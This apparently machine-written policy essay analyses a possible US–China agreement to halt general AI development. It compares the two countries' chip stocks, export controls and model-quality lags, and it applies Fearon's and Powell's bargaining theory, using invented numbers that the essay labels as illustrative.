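# The compute gap and the model-quality gap in a United States–China agreement to halt AI development

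## What would an AI halt stop, and what is compute?

An AI halt is an agreement between states to stop the development of more capable general AI, either for a set time or until certain conditions hold. General AI means systems like ChatGPT that handle many kinds of task, unlike software that only steers a car or reads X-rays. People would keep using existing systems during a halt. Any halt would have to start with the United States and China, because most leading AI companies are in those two countries.

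The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has published a full draft treaty of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper's main concern is that companies will build AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task before anyone knows how to give it safe goals, which could lead to human extinction. It adds that a halt would also help against war, mass unemployment and criminal misuse, so a government could want one without sharing that concern.

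They concede that the political will for it does not exist yet. The government talks on AI that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to in May 2026 had a much smaller aim than halting development, at least by the American account. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors".

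### From one chip to a country's compute

An AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, with hundreds of billions or more in the largest systems. Training sets those numbers. A computer feeds the model text or other data, measures how far its output falls from the target, adjusts every parameter slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to answer a user's question. After the first long training run, companies keep adjusting the parameters to make the model better at reasoning or following instructions, and Scher and colleagues count this as training too.

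Both training and inference come down almost entirely to multiplying and adding. An AI chip is a processor that does a great many of these sums at once. One such sum is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP that went into it:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second for each chip × seconds of running time

Take the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that has become the usual yardstick. It performs 989 trillion FLOP per second at the precision Scher and colleagues use for counting. Sixteen H100s together perform about 1.6 × 10^16 per second, and a week has 604,800 seconds, so in one week they get through roughly 10^22 FLOP, or ten billion trillion sums. The sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. (Chips seldom keep up their rated speed in practice, so a real run would take somewhat longer.)

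For a leading model, 10^22 FLOP is very little. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, took about 3 × 10^24, three hundred times as much. Training it on the same sixteen chips would take six years. With sixteen thousand chips it would take a little over two days, if they all ran at full speed and lost no time passing data to one another. Large stocks of chips matter so much because they shorten training in this way. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, estimates that OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4. The biggest models of 2025 used tens or hundreds of thousands of newer chips.

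"Compute" means the processing work that chips do and, more loosely, the stock of chips that can do it. A country's installed compute is all the AI chips it has running. A new chip may do several times the work of an old one, so analysts convert each type into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its speed. This conversion measures only speed, but inference also depends heavily on how quickly a chip can reach its memory. A chip with modest speed and very good memory is therefore more useful for running models than its H100-equivalent figure suggests. Nvidia built such a chip for China, described below.

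Phillips-Robins (2025) points out in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that companies need these chips to serve customers and try out new methods, as well as to train the next model, and that OpenAI spent most of its compute in 2024 on research rather than on training or running its public models. Better products bring in revenue, which buys more chips, so an early advantage tends to grow.

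The national total can also overstate the difference between two rivals. The CSIS paper argues that China can match the largest American training run with fewer chips than America has, provided one laboratory has enough of them in one place. It concludes that China can probably do this for some years, until a single run requires millions of chips. I find this persuasive about any one model, but much less so about everything else chips are used for.

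### Three things to freeze

The parties could agree to a compute-threshold freeze, under which nobody trains a model with more than a stated number of FLOP. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and inspecting those between 10^22 and 10^24. A compute limit is convenient because, before a run begins, anyone can calculate its FLOP from the chips and time it will use. They say they would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before a model is trained, so they use compute as a stand-in.

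Compute is an imperfect stand-in for ability. Researchers keep finding better methods, so the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year, a trend called algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues put the historical rate at about threefold a year, with occasional jumps such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. At the threefold rate, after two years a training run at the legal limit would reach a level of ability that had once taken nine times as much compute. Scher and colleagues' draft therefore also bans much research into training methods, which is probably its most intrusive part.

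The alternative is a capability-based freeze, under which nobody may build a model above a stated level of measured ability. The parties would agree on tests, perhaps of skill at hacking or at doing AI research, and on a score that no new model may pass. This limits the worrying abilities directly, and better training methods do not weaken it. But a model can be tested only once it exists, so a forbidden model may already be on somebody's servers by the time the tests identify it. Scher and colleagues insist on stopping earlier because, once a dangerous model exists, governments have to police its use as well as the training of new models, which takes far more invasive inspection. The two forms of freeze can overlap. Under their draft, inspectors could suspend a medium-sized training run, well within the FLOP limit, if the model began to show worrying abilities.

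A third possibility is to freeze the chips themselves, by stopping production or even destroying the existing stock. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a state that wanted to cheat would first have to rebuild its chip industry and data centers, which might take a decade or more and give other states plenty of time to respond. They reject the idea because it would also end the safe use of present-day AI. Instead, they propose a register. Within 120 days, each state would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Each country would keep its chips, so any existing gap in chip numbers would remain.

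The two main designs for a halt are a limit on the size of training runs and a limit on the ability of models, and both depend on the stock of chips.

### How Washington came to limit China's chips

China's stock is small largely because of American export controls. On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration banned sales to China of AI chips above a set level of performance. According to *Back to the Future*, an analysis by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, the aim was to open as wide a lead in AI as possible. Separate controls on chipmaking machines were meant to slow China's own production. Nvidia responded by selling slightly weaker chips that complied with the rules. According to the CSIS paper, Chinese buyers purchased 790,000 of these before Washington tightened the limits in October 2023.

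Nvidia then designed the H20, introduced in late 2023. It has much less raw speed than the H100 but strong memory, so it is poor for training large models and good for inference. The Trump administration restricted it on April 9, 2025, the same day it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%. The administration reversed the decision in July, and Nvidia announced on July 14 that the government had assured it of licenses. Some officials then said the ban had been meant as negotiating leverage from the start, which Rhodium Group notes they had never said before.

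A larger change came in December 2025, when Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is a successor to the H100 and is suited to both training and inference. Phillips-Robins judged it about 30% more powerful than the best Chinese chip of the time. The formal rule followed on January 15, 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) explains that officials would now weigh each application on its merits instead of starting from a presumption of refusal. Sales to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, and Washington would take 25%.

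In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Much of the reluctance to trade came from Beijing. The Fudan researchers cite Chinese worries that the chips could be tampered with or given hidden back doors during the American tests, and a wish not to build important infrastructure on a supply that Washington could cut off. China let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, only in August, and James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

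It is hard to say how many Nvidia H200s China has received, and approvals are a poor guide to installed compute. According to House committee records covered in Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, the United States approved nearly 880,000 chips, including a comparable AMD model. Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, enough to buy fewer than 80,000 chips at the H100 price given by Scher and colleagues. Financial Express cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That is hard to reconcile with the sales figure unless Nvidia had yet to book most of those chips as sold.

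Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting time on them in Southeast Asian data centers, a practice that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces to gaps in the 2023 rules. On November 15, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule against such remote access, which took effect on November 19 (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit given in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) works out to about 760 H100s. Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licenses, again or for the first time, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

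Two days before the rule took effect, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether the stop was permanent. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* confirms that Nvidia's two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin, remain under an American ban. As of late November 2026, a Chinese company can in principle get an American license for a chip two generations old, but Nvidia no longer ships that chip to China and Beijing may not let it in.

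Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed close behind. On Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between rival answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, while Phillips-Robins put the American advantage in installed compute at more than tenfold a few months earlier. A halt would have to set one limit for two countries that are almost level in model quality and very far apart in compute. A limit on FLOP would restrict a resource that America has in abundance and China lacks, while a limit on ability would apply where the two countries are nearly equal and leave each country's chips in place.

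## How far behind is China in models, and how far in compute?

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly four to ten months on most tests that measure the gap in months. Some commentators put the two countries near parity, but that claim is disputed. Much of the evidence for it comes from Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Arena figures from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. In May 2023 the best American model had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. By March 2026 the gap had shrunk to 39 points, the 2.7% mentioned above.

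The percentage means very little. Arena points work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters and the zero is arbitrary. Adding a thousand points to every model would shrink the percentage and change nothing about the models. The difference in points, d, does convert into something concrete, the share of votes that the higher-rated model should win:

share of votes = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

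A 39-point rating lead implies a 56% win rate, and a 300-point lead implies 85%. So American models have gone from winning at least 85% of these contests to winning slightly more than half. The models really have converged in this kind of contest, but most voters ask everyday questions, which both models answer well, and judge by reading the replies. They therefore seldom learn which model would do better at several hours of difficult programming.

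### Lags in months

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models and chips, combines many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates from these scores that Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to match American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the top of the index in that time has been American.

The gap has varied considerably around the average. In July 2025 Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model that scored 145.3, about two points below Grok 4, which the American company xAI released the same month. By December Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.0, while new models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek still scored about 145. Each score has an uncertainty range several points wide, so the July gap may not reflect a real difference, but the nine-point gap between Google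 and DeepSeek in December is larger than the uncertainty.

In spring 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated in its technical paper that its V4 model was about three to six months behind the best models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

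The choice of tests probably accounts for part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones on 17 tests. The open models were four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private tests, whose questions are not available to developers. Public questions get into training data, and developers also tune their models to do well on well-known tests. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models, so the gap between open and closed models is a fair guide to the gap between China and the United States, though not a direct measure of it.

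The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared the hacking skill of open and closed models. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

Another result from the same month gives less reason to think China is catching up. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the latest American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes one of the tests, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting each of 41 security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript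 in Chrome. The leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 scored far lower, although it beat GLM-5.2.

The two results are compatible because a lag in months is not the same as a gap in ability. If American models improve very quickly for half a year, a Chinese model can match the best American model from six months ago and still be far weaker than today's. CFR mentions significant gains in the American models announced in April, and suggests that the gap may be widening because American companies now use AI to speed up development of their next models.

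These comparisons also leave out unreleased models. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20, 2024 and released it on April 16, 2025. For almost four months, more than half the average Chinese lag, outsiders could not run their own full set of tests on o3. Chinese laboratories presumably have unreleased models too. Nobody outside the companies can compare these unreleased models, so the published lags measure only released ones and may differ noticeably from the real gap between the laboratories.

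### How many chips each country has

The compute gap is harder to measure because neither governments nor cloud companies publish a full count. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The estimate is meant to cover all the chips they bought legally, smuggled, made or rented abroad, and it relies mostly on data up to the end of 2025.

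| Where the compute comes from | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its known models, and reached nearly the same total. ChinaTalk still claims only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten.

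Epoch AI puts the world's stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents, so China could use about 14% of it. Other estimates of China's share are lower, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. That figure excludes smuggled and rented chips. Ownership is a poor guide to use in the United States too, where OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

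A count by location is probably the most useful for a treaty, since inspectors would have to visit the chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. An older estimate by Phillips-Robins is more than ten to one. A reasonable range for the gap in installed compute is seven to ten times, though Chinese use of chips abroad would narrow it somewhat.

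Smuggled chips account for much of the uncertainty about China's compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, roughly a third of the compute inside China, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One method added up the chips that court cases and press investigations had traced out of legal supply chains, then allowed for undetected cases, and gave about 530,000. The other estimated the number of sellers in China's gray market and how much each one sold, and gave about 700,000. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that the authorities and journalists detect, which the researchers put anywhere between 10% and 80%.

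Customs records offer some independent evidence of chip smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggled chips may provide less compute than the same number of legally bought chips, because Nvidia does not repair them.

Chips abroad are the largest and most uncertain part of ChinaTalk's count. Much of this compute is in Southeast Asia, including a cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 should slow the growth of this overseas compute more than it reduces the existing stock. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems too pessimistic. The chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly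 with one another, but the distance to Beijing matters little if they are all in the same building in Johor.

ChinaTalk's total also understates China's inference capacity, since the roughly 1.5 million H20s that Chinese companies bought count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

### How many chips each country adds in a year

The gap is wider in the computing power added each year, which shows where the stock is heading. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025. It expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to make 880,000, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output and at most 6% within the uncertainty range. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with roughly a seventh of the rated computing power.

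Nvidia sells worldwide, but most of these chips go to the United States, and American companies also have other suppliers. Google's own chips alone added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei will make in the whole year.

Memory is Huawei's main problem. Fast AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make this year, only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM, and half will use a slower kind of memory that suits part of inference.

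On this basis, Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei could make about 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028 if it uses only Chinese-made HBM. Huawei's output would be about a million H100-equivalents, hardly more than in 2026, while Nvidia's would approach 100 million. Measured by memory speed rather than arithmetic speed, Huawei's output would be 3.2% of Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply to it, which Epoch AI considers implausible, the 1% would rise to 11%. Under an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

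Chinese companies other than Huawei, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, have supplied a little over a fifth of Chinese-made AI chips, by ChinaTalk's count. They compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory.

China could add computing power much faster by importing chips than by making them. An H200 does arithmetic at about the speed of an H100, so the nearly 880,000 H200s that Washington approved would have matched Huawei's entire 2026 output in computing power. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calculates that importing three million H200s in one year would exceed what China could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

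The two governments had made the H200 trade difficult even before Nvidia stopped it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, the United States allowed Chinese buyers to use H200s only inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

China might add roughly 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute in 2026. This includes 880,000 from Huawei, perhaps 200,000 from other Chinese makers, about 80,000 H200s, going by Nvidia's sales, and 480,000 from smuggling if it continues at the 2025 rate estimated by Epoch AI. If 72% of Nvidia's output goes to the United States, America would add more than 16 million, even without Google's chips. That is at least ten times China's addition, whereas America's existing stock is about seven times China's. Compute inside China would nearly double in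 the year, but America's would more than double.

### One model and a whole country's chips

The United States can have seven or ten times as many chips as China but lead by only a few months in models, largely because, as the CSIS paper said, a single training run uses a small part of a country's chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. Epoch AI puts this at only 7% of the largest American site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Yet 81,000 H100s at full speed would need only nine or ten days to perform the roughly 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-5. At a third of full speed, which is more realistic, they would need a month.

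Software makes training on Huawei's chips harder than their computing power alone would imply. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, with Huawei's engineers helping on site, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia's chips.

Using more compute to train a model does not guarantee a better one. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly eight times as much as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher on the capabilities index. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, some 33 times less than Grok 4, and scored within about two points of it. Epoch AI marks all three compute estimates as speculative. By firmer estimates, DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, took about a fifth of the compute of the original GPT-4, from March 2023, and scored well above it.

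This is algorithmic progress, and it helps a follower most because the follower can adopt methods that the leader had to discover. Diffusion is the spread of methods and model outputs from leader to follower. Published papers are the oldest channel, and they spread ideas in both directions. Rogelberg cites Stanford's finding that China received 20.6% of citations in AI research in 2024, against 12.6% for the United States. Researchers also bring knowledge with them when they move. About a quarter of the researchers behind DeepSeek's main papers had studied at American institutions, and most of those returned to China, though nearly all of DeepSeek's researchers had some education or training in China.

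Chinese companies can also learn from models whose weights are public. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, so any Chinese company could run it, study its internals or continue training it. Chinese companies also release the weights of most of their own leading models. When DeepSeek publishes a model, Moonshot and Alibaba can learn from it without repeating DeepSeek's experiments, which partly makes up for each company's smaller stock of chips.

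Distillation is the most direct channel, and the one American companies object to most. The follower sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Copying a worked solution takes much less compute than finding one by trial and error. But the follower needs access to the stronger model, and the leader can close suspicious accounts or hide the model's reasoning steps.

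A distilled model also tends to inherit the gaps in its teacher's answers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results at hacking. This is plausible because American companies train their public models to refuse many hacking requests, which would leave few good answers to copy. But it is a conjecture, and no reliable public measure shows how much distillation contributed to any Chinese model.

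### The lag that a compute shortfall would cause

A simple formula estimates how far behind China would be if compute were the only difference between the two countries. Suppose the leader trains a model today, and the follower can afford a run only 1/r as large. Two things help the follower over time. Algorithmic progress divides the compute needed to match that model by g each year, and the follower's own compute grows by a factor of k each year. After t years its position has improved by (g × k)^t, and it catches up with today's model when this equals r. Solving for t gives

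t = ln r / (ln g + ln k)

With r = 10 and g = k = 3, the formula gives 2.303 / (1.099 + 1.099) = 1.05 years, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 12.6 months behind. China does better than that. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of seven months, CAISI estimates eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and AISI estimates four to seven months for hacking skill.

The value of k widens the difference. Threefold growth a year is generous to China, because compute inside the country will roughly double in 2026. The table gives the lag in months for several values of r and k, with algorithmic progress kept at threefold a year.

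| Compute ratio r | k = 3 | k = 2 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 7 | 10.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| 33 | 19.1 | 23.4 | 27.9 |

The value of r probably matters most here. The ratio of ten compares whole countries, and a company that puts most of its chips into one run can face a much smaller ratio for that run. With g = k = 3, a lag of seven months implies a compute ratio of 3.6. The estimated compute of GPT-5 was 4.4 times that of Qwen3-Max, which would give a lag of about eight months, so on those figures the formula roughly accounts for a seven-month lag. But if Grok 4 is used instead of GPT-5, the ratio is 33 and the formula predicts a lag of 19 months or more, which is longer than any lag Epoch AI has measured.

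Diffusion is the other main candidate explanation. The formula assumes that both countries benefit equally from better methods, so it already accounts for the effect of published papers. It doesn't account for distillation, which gives the follower some of the benefit of the leader's compute without the chips.

The measured lags may also understate how far behind China is. On private tests the lag is eight to ten months, fairly close to what a seven-to-one compute gap would produce. The data do not show how much of the remaining difference between the measured and expected lags comes from diffusion and how much from Chinese companies concentrating their chips on a few runs. This matters because an agreement to halt development could slow diffusion without stopping companies from concentrating their chips.

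### Where the compute gap shows

A shortage of chips mostly affects work that test scores on finished models don't measure, most clearly experiments. Suppose a laboratory tests each new training method with a trial run of 10^23 FLOP. One H100 at full speed performs about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so a trial would take it nearly 1,200 days. A laboratory with 100,000 chips can run 85 such trials a day, and one with 10,000 can run eight or nine. By choosing its trials well and copying what others have found, the smaller laboratory may produce a final model that is nearly as good, but it will have tried a tenth as many ideas and made fewer discoveries itself.

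Serving customers also takes chips. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. That is close to the ratio in compute, but chips cannot account for the whole revenue gap because prices and customers' habits also differ between the two countries. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Rogelberg, though the Chinese figure excludes state funding.

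Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been the main constraint on China's AI progress. The finding that Chinese models are only months behind is consistent with her view, since with better access to those chips they might be level or ahead.

The compute gap could matter most through AI agents that do research. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks on its own, writing code, running it and correcting its mistakes. Each copy occupies chips for as long as it works, so a country with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many copies of a similar agent. While people do most of the research, China's large supply of trained researchers makes up for some of its shortage of chips. As agents take over more of the work, the number of chips increasingly determines how much research labor a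 country has as well.

If agents at an American company find a training method that halves the compute a model needs, and the company keeps it secret, the formula treats this as a doubling of r. With g = k = 3, that adds nearly four months to China's lag.

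## Why would the two states value the same halt differently?

A government deciding whether to sign a halt would compare it with the future it expects otherwise. If development stopped today, the United States and China would keep models of nearly equal quality, with China a few months behind. Without a halt, American companies would go on using seven to ten times as many chips as Chinese companies for experiments and, increasingly, for AI agents that do research. Washington may therefore expect its lead to grow, and Beijing may fear that it will, so the compute gap matters to the decision even while the models are almost level.

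### The terms both sides would accept

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of such decisions in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked why states ever fight, given that war costs both sides something. Suppose that two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost A an amount a and B an amount b. War is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. If they divide the territory peacefully and A takes a share x, both do better than by fighting whenever

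p − a < x < p + b

The distance between the two ends is a + b, the total cost of the war. As long as war costs anything, some division exists that both states prefer to fighting.

A state's outside option is what it expects to get without an agreement. The bargaining range is the set of terms that both states prefer to their outside options. In the territorial dispute, the outside option is war. A state that would probably win has a good outside option, so it can insist on a larger share of the territory.

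Fearon then explained why states can fail to reach a deal that would suit them both. One reason is that each state has private information about its own strength and an incentive to exaggerate it, so the two may disagree about how a war would end. Another is that the states may not trust each other to keep to the terms. He thought disputes over things that cannot be divided were a less important reason, because a state can usually compensate its rival with something else.

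For AI, the outside option is a continued race. The main benefit a halt could bring is a lower risk of catastrophe, such as losing control of a very capable system. The two states would be dividing the influence that advanced AI gives them over the world economy, war and other countries. A treaty could not assign shares of that influence directly, but its terms would affect them. A limit that stops models near their present level would prevent the United States from using its chips to build a larger lead. If the agreement also fixed each country's stock of chips, China's chip deficit would become permanent.

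### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that each government values an outcome by this rule:

payoff = probability of avoiding catastrophe × (1 + 4 × share of influence)

The two countries' shares of influence add up to 1. A state that survives with no influence gets a payoff of 1, a state that survives with all of it gets 5, and a catastrophe gives both states 0. Suppose also that a race would end with the United States holding 0.7 of the influence and China 0.3, and that a halt still carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, because somebody might cheat or an existing system might do great harm. These numbers are made up to show how the parts of the problem fit together, and they are not evidence about what either government would accept.

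If racing carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, it is worth 0.6 × (1 + 4 × 0.7) = 2.28 to the United States and 0.6 × (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 1.32 to China. A halt that leaves the United States a share s is worth 0.9 × (1 + 4s) to it, which is more than 2.28 if s is above 0.38. The same halt is worth 0.9 × (1 + 4 × (1 − s)) to China, which is more than 1.32 if s is below 0.88. Both governments would therefore accept a halt that leaves the United States any share between 0.38 and 0.88.

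If the race carries a risk of only 15%, racing is worth 3.23 to the United States and 1.87 to China, and the range of US shares that both would accept shrinks to between 0.65 and 0.73. A halt that fixes models near parity and leaves the United States a share of 0.55 is worth 2.88 to it, so it would rather race. A halt that also fixes chip stocks might leave China a share of only 0.2, which is worth 1.62 to it, so China would rather race too. The table gives the results for four levels of risk.

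| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Lowest US share Washington accepts | Highest US share Beijing accepts | Halt that leaves the US 0.55 | Halt that leaves China 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.70 | US refuses | China refuses |
| 15% | 0.65 | 0.73 | US refuses | China refuses |
| 25% | 0.54 | 0.79 | Both accept | China refuses |
| 40% | 0.38 | 0.88 | Both accept | Both accept |

A little algebra gives the width of the range:

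width = 1.5 × (1 − chance of surviving a race / chance of surviving a halt)

The expected shares of influence do not appear in this formula, so they move the range up or down without changing its width. If the United States expected to end the race with 0.8 instead of 0.7, the range at 15% risk would move from 0.65–0.73 to 0.74–0.83. The compute gap therefore affects which terms are acceptable, by improving what the United States can expect without a deal, while the danger of racing determines how wide the range is. When a race is no more dangerous than a halt, the range shrinks to a single point and neither side gains anything by signing.

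The weight of 4 on influence is also a guess. With a weight of 1, a government would care more about surviving than about coming out ahead, and the range at 15% risk would widen to 0.61–0.77. If governments cared only about influence, the range would narrow to 0.66–0.72. In each case, the United States refuses the halt that leaves it 0.55, and China refuses the one that leaves it 0.2.

If the two states disagree about how the race would end, there may be no deal that both would accept. Suppose the United States expects to finish with a 0.8 share and China expects to finish with 0.4, which cannot both be right. At 15% risk, the United States would insist on at least 0.74 and China on at least 0.36, which add up to more than 1. At 40% risk, they would settle for 0.45 and 0.18, so a deal would still be possible despite their optimism.

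This is Fearon's problem of private information, which is common in AI. Companies hold unreleased models that outsiders cannot test, and nobody has a full count of China's chips. Official boasts help little because a state can make them whether or not they are true. A rival learns more from actions that require a sacrifice, and China's small orders of H200s look like such an action, since they leave its companies with less compute. Bessent read the small orders as a sign that China is building its own supply, which he judged "probably many years behind" in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Beijing's distrust of imported chips would keep the orders small even if it had little confidence in its own.

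The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If Washington puts the risk of racing at 15% and Beijing puts it at 40%, the United States still demands 0.65, but China would now accept as little as 0.12, so a halt that left China 0.2 would suit both. The less worried government gets better terms, so each has a reason to sound calmer than it is, and public statements of unconcern are weak evidence of what either believes.

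### Why the date of signing matters

The outside option can change while the two sides talk. The political scientist Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that such changes can make bargaining fail even when both states know everything about each other. A state that expects to grow weaker wants a settlement based on its present strength. Its rival may promise to respect one, but will later be strong enough to demand better terms. If the coming shift in power is larger than what the two would save by avoiding war, the weakening state may do best to fight at once.

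Powell wrote about war, but part of the argument also applies to a halt. A state that expects its position to worsen wants an agreement sooner and wants it to last, while its rival has a reason to wait.

In the earlier example, a halt that stops both countries where they stand leaves the United States 0.55. Suppose that American chips would improve that position by 0.05 a year. At 15% risk, Washington would refuse the halt now but accept it in about two years, when it would leave the United States 0.65. Beijing would prefer to sign today, and after about three and a half years it would no longer want to sign at all. Two more years of racing would also expose both countries to some of the danger that a halt could avoid.

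The incentives change if China is catching up and the race would end level, at 0.5 each. At 15% risk, both states would then accept a halt only if the United States' share were between 0.46 and 0.54, so the United States would accept 0.55 but China would refuse. When racing seems fairly safe, a halt in place can suit both governments only if they expect the race to change their shares little.

Which forecast is better depends largely on chips. There is a good case that American export controls will hurt China more as time passes. China's stockpile of foreign memory is running out while the United States adds compute at least ten times as fast as China does, and research agents would make that difference matter more.

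The controls may instead push China to build an industry that eventually frees it from American suppliers. Trump made a version of this argument after the Shenzhen meeting, when he said he would accept selling China no chips at all but warned that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). On the optimistic forecast for Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be perhaps fifteen times this year's.

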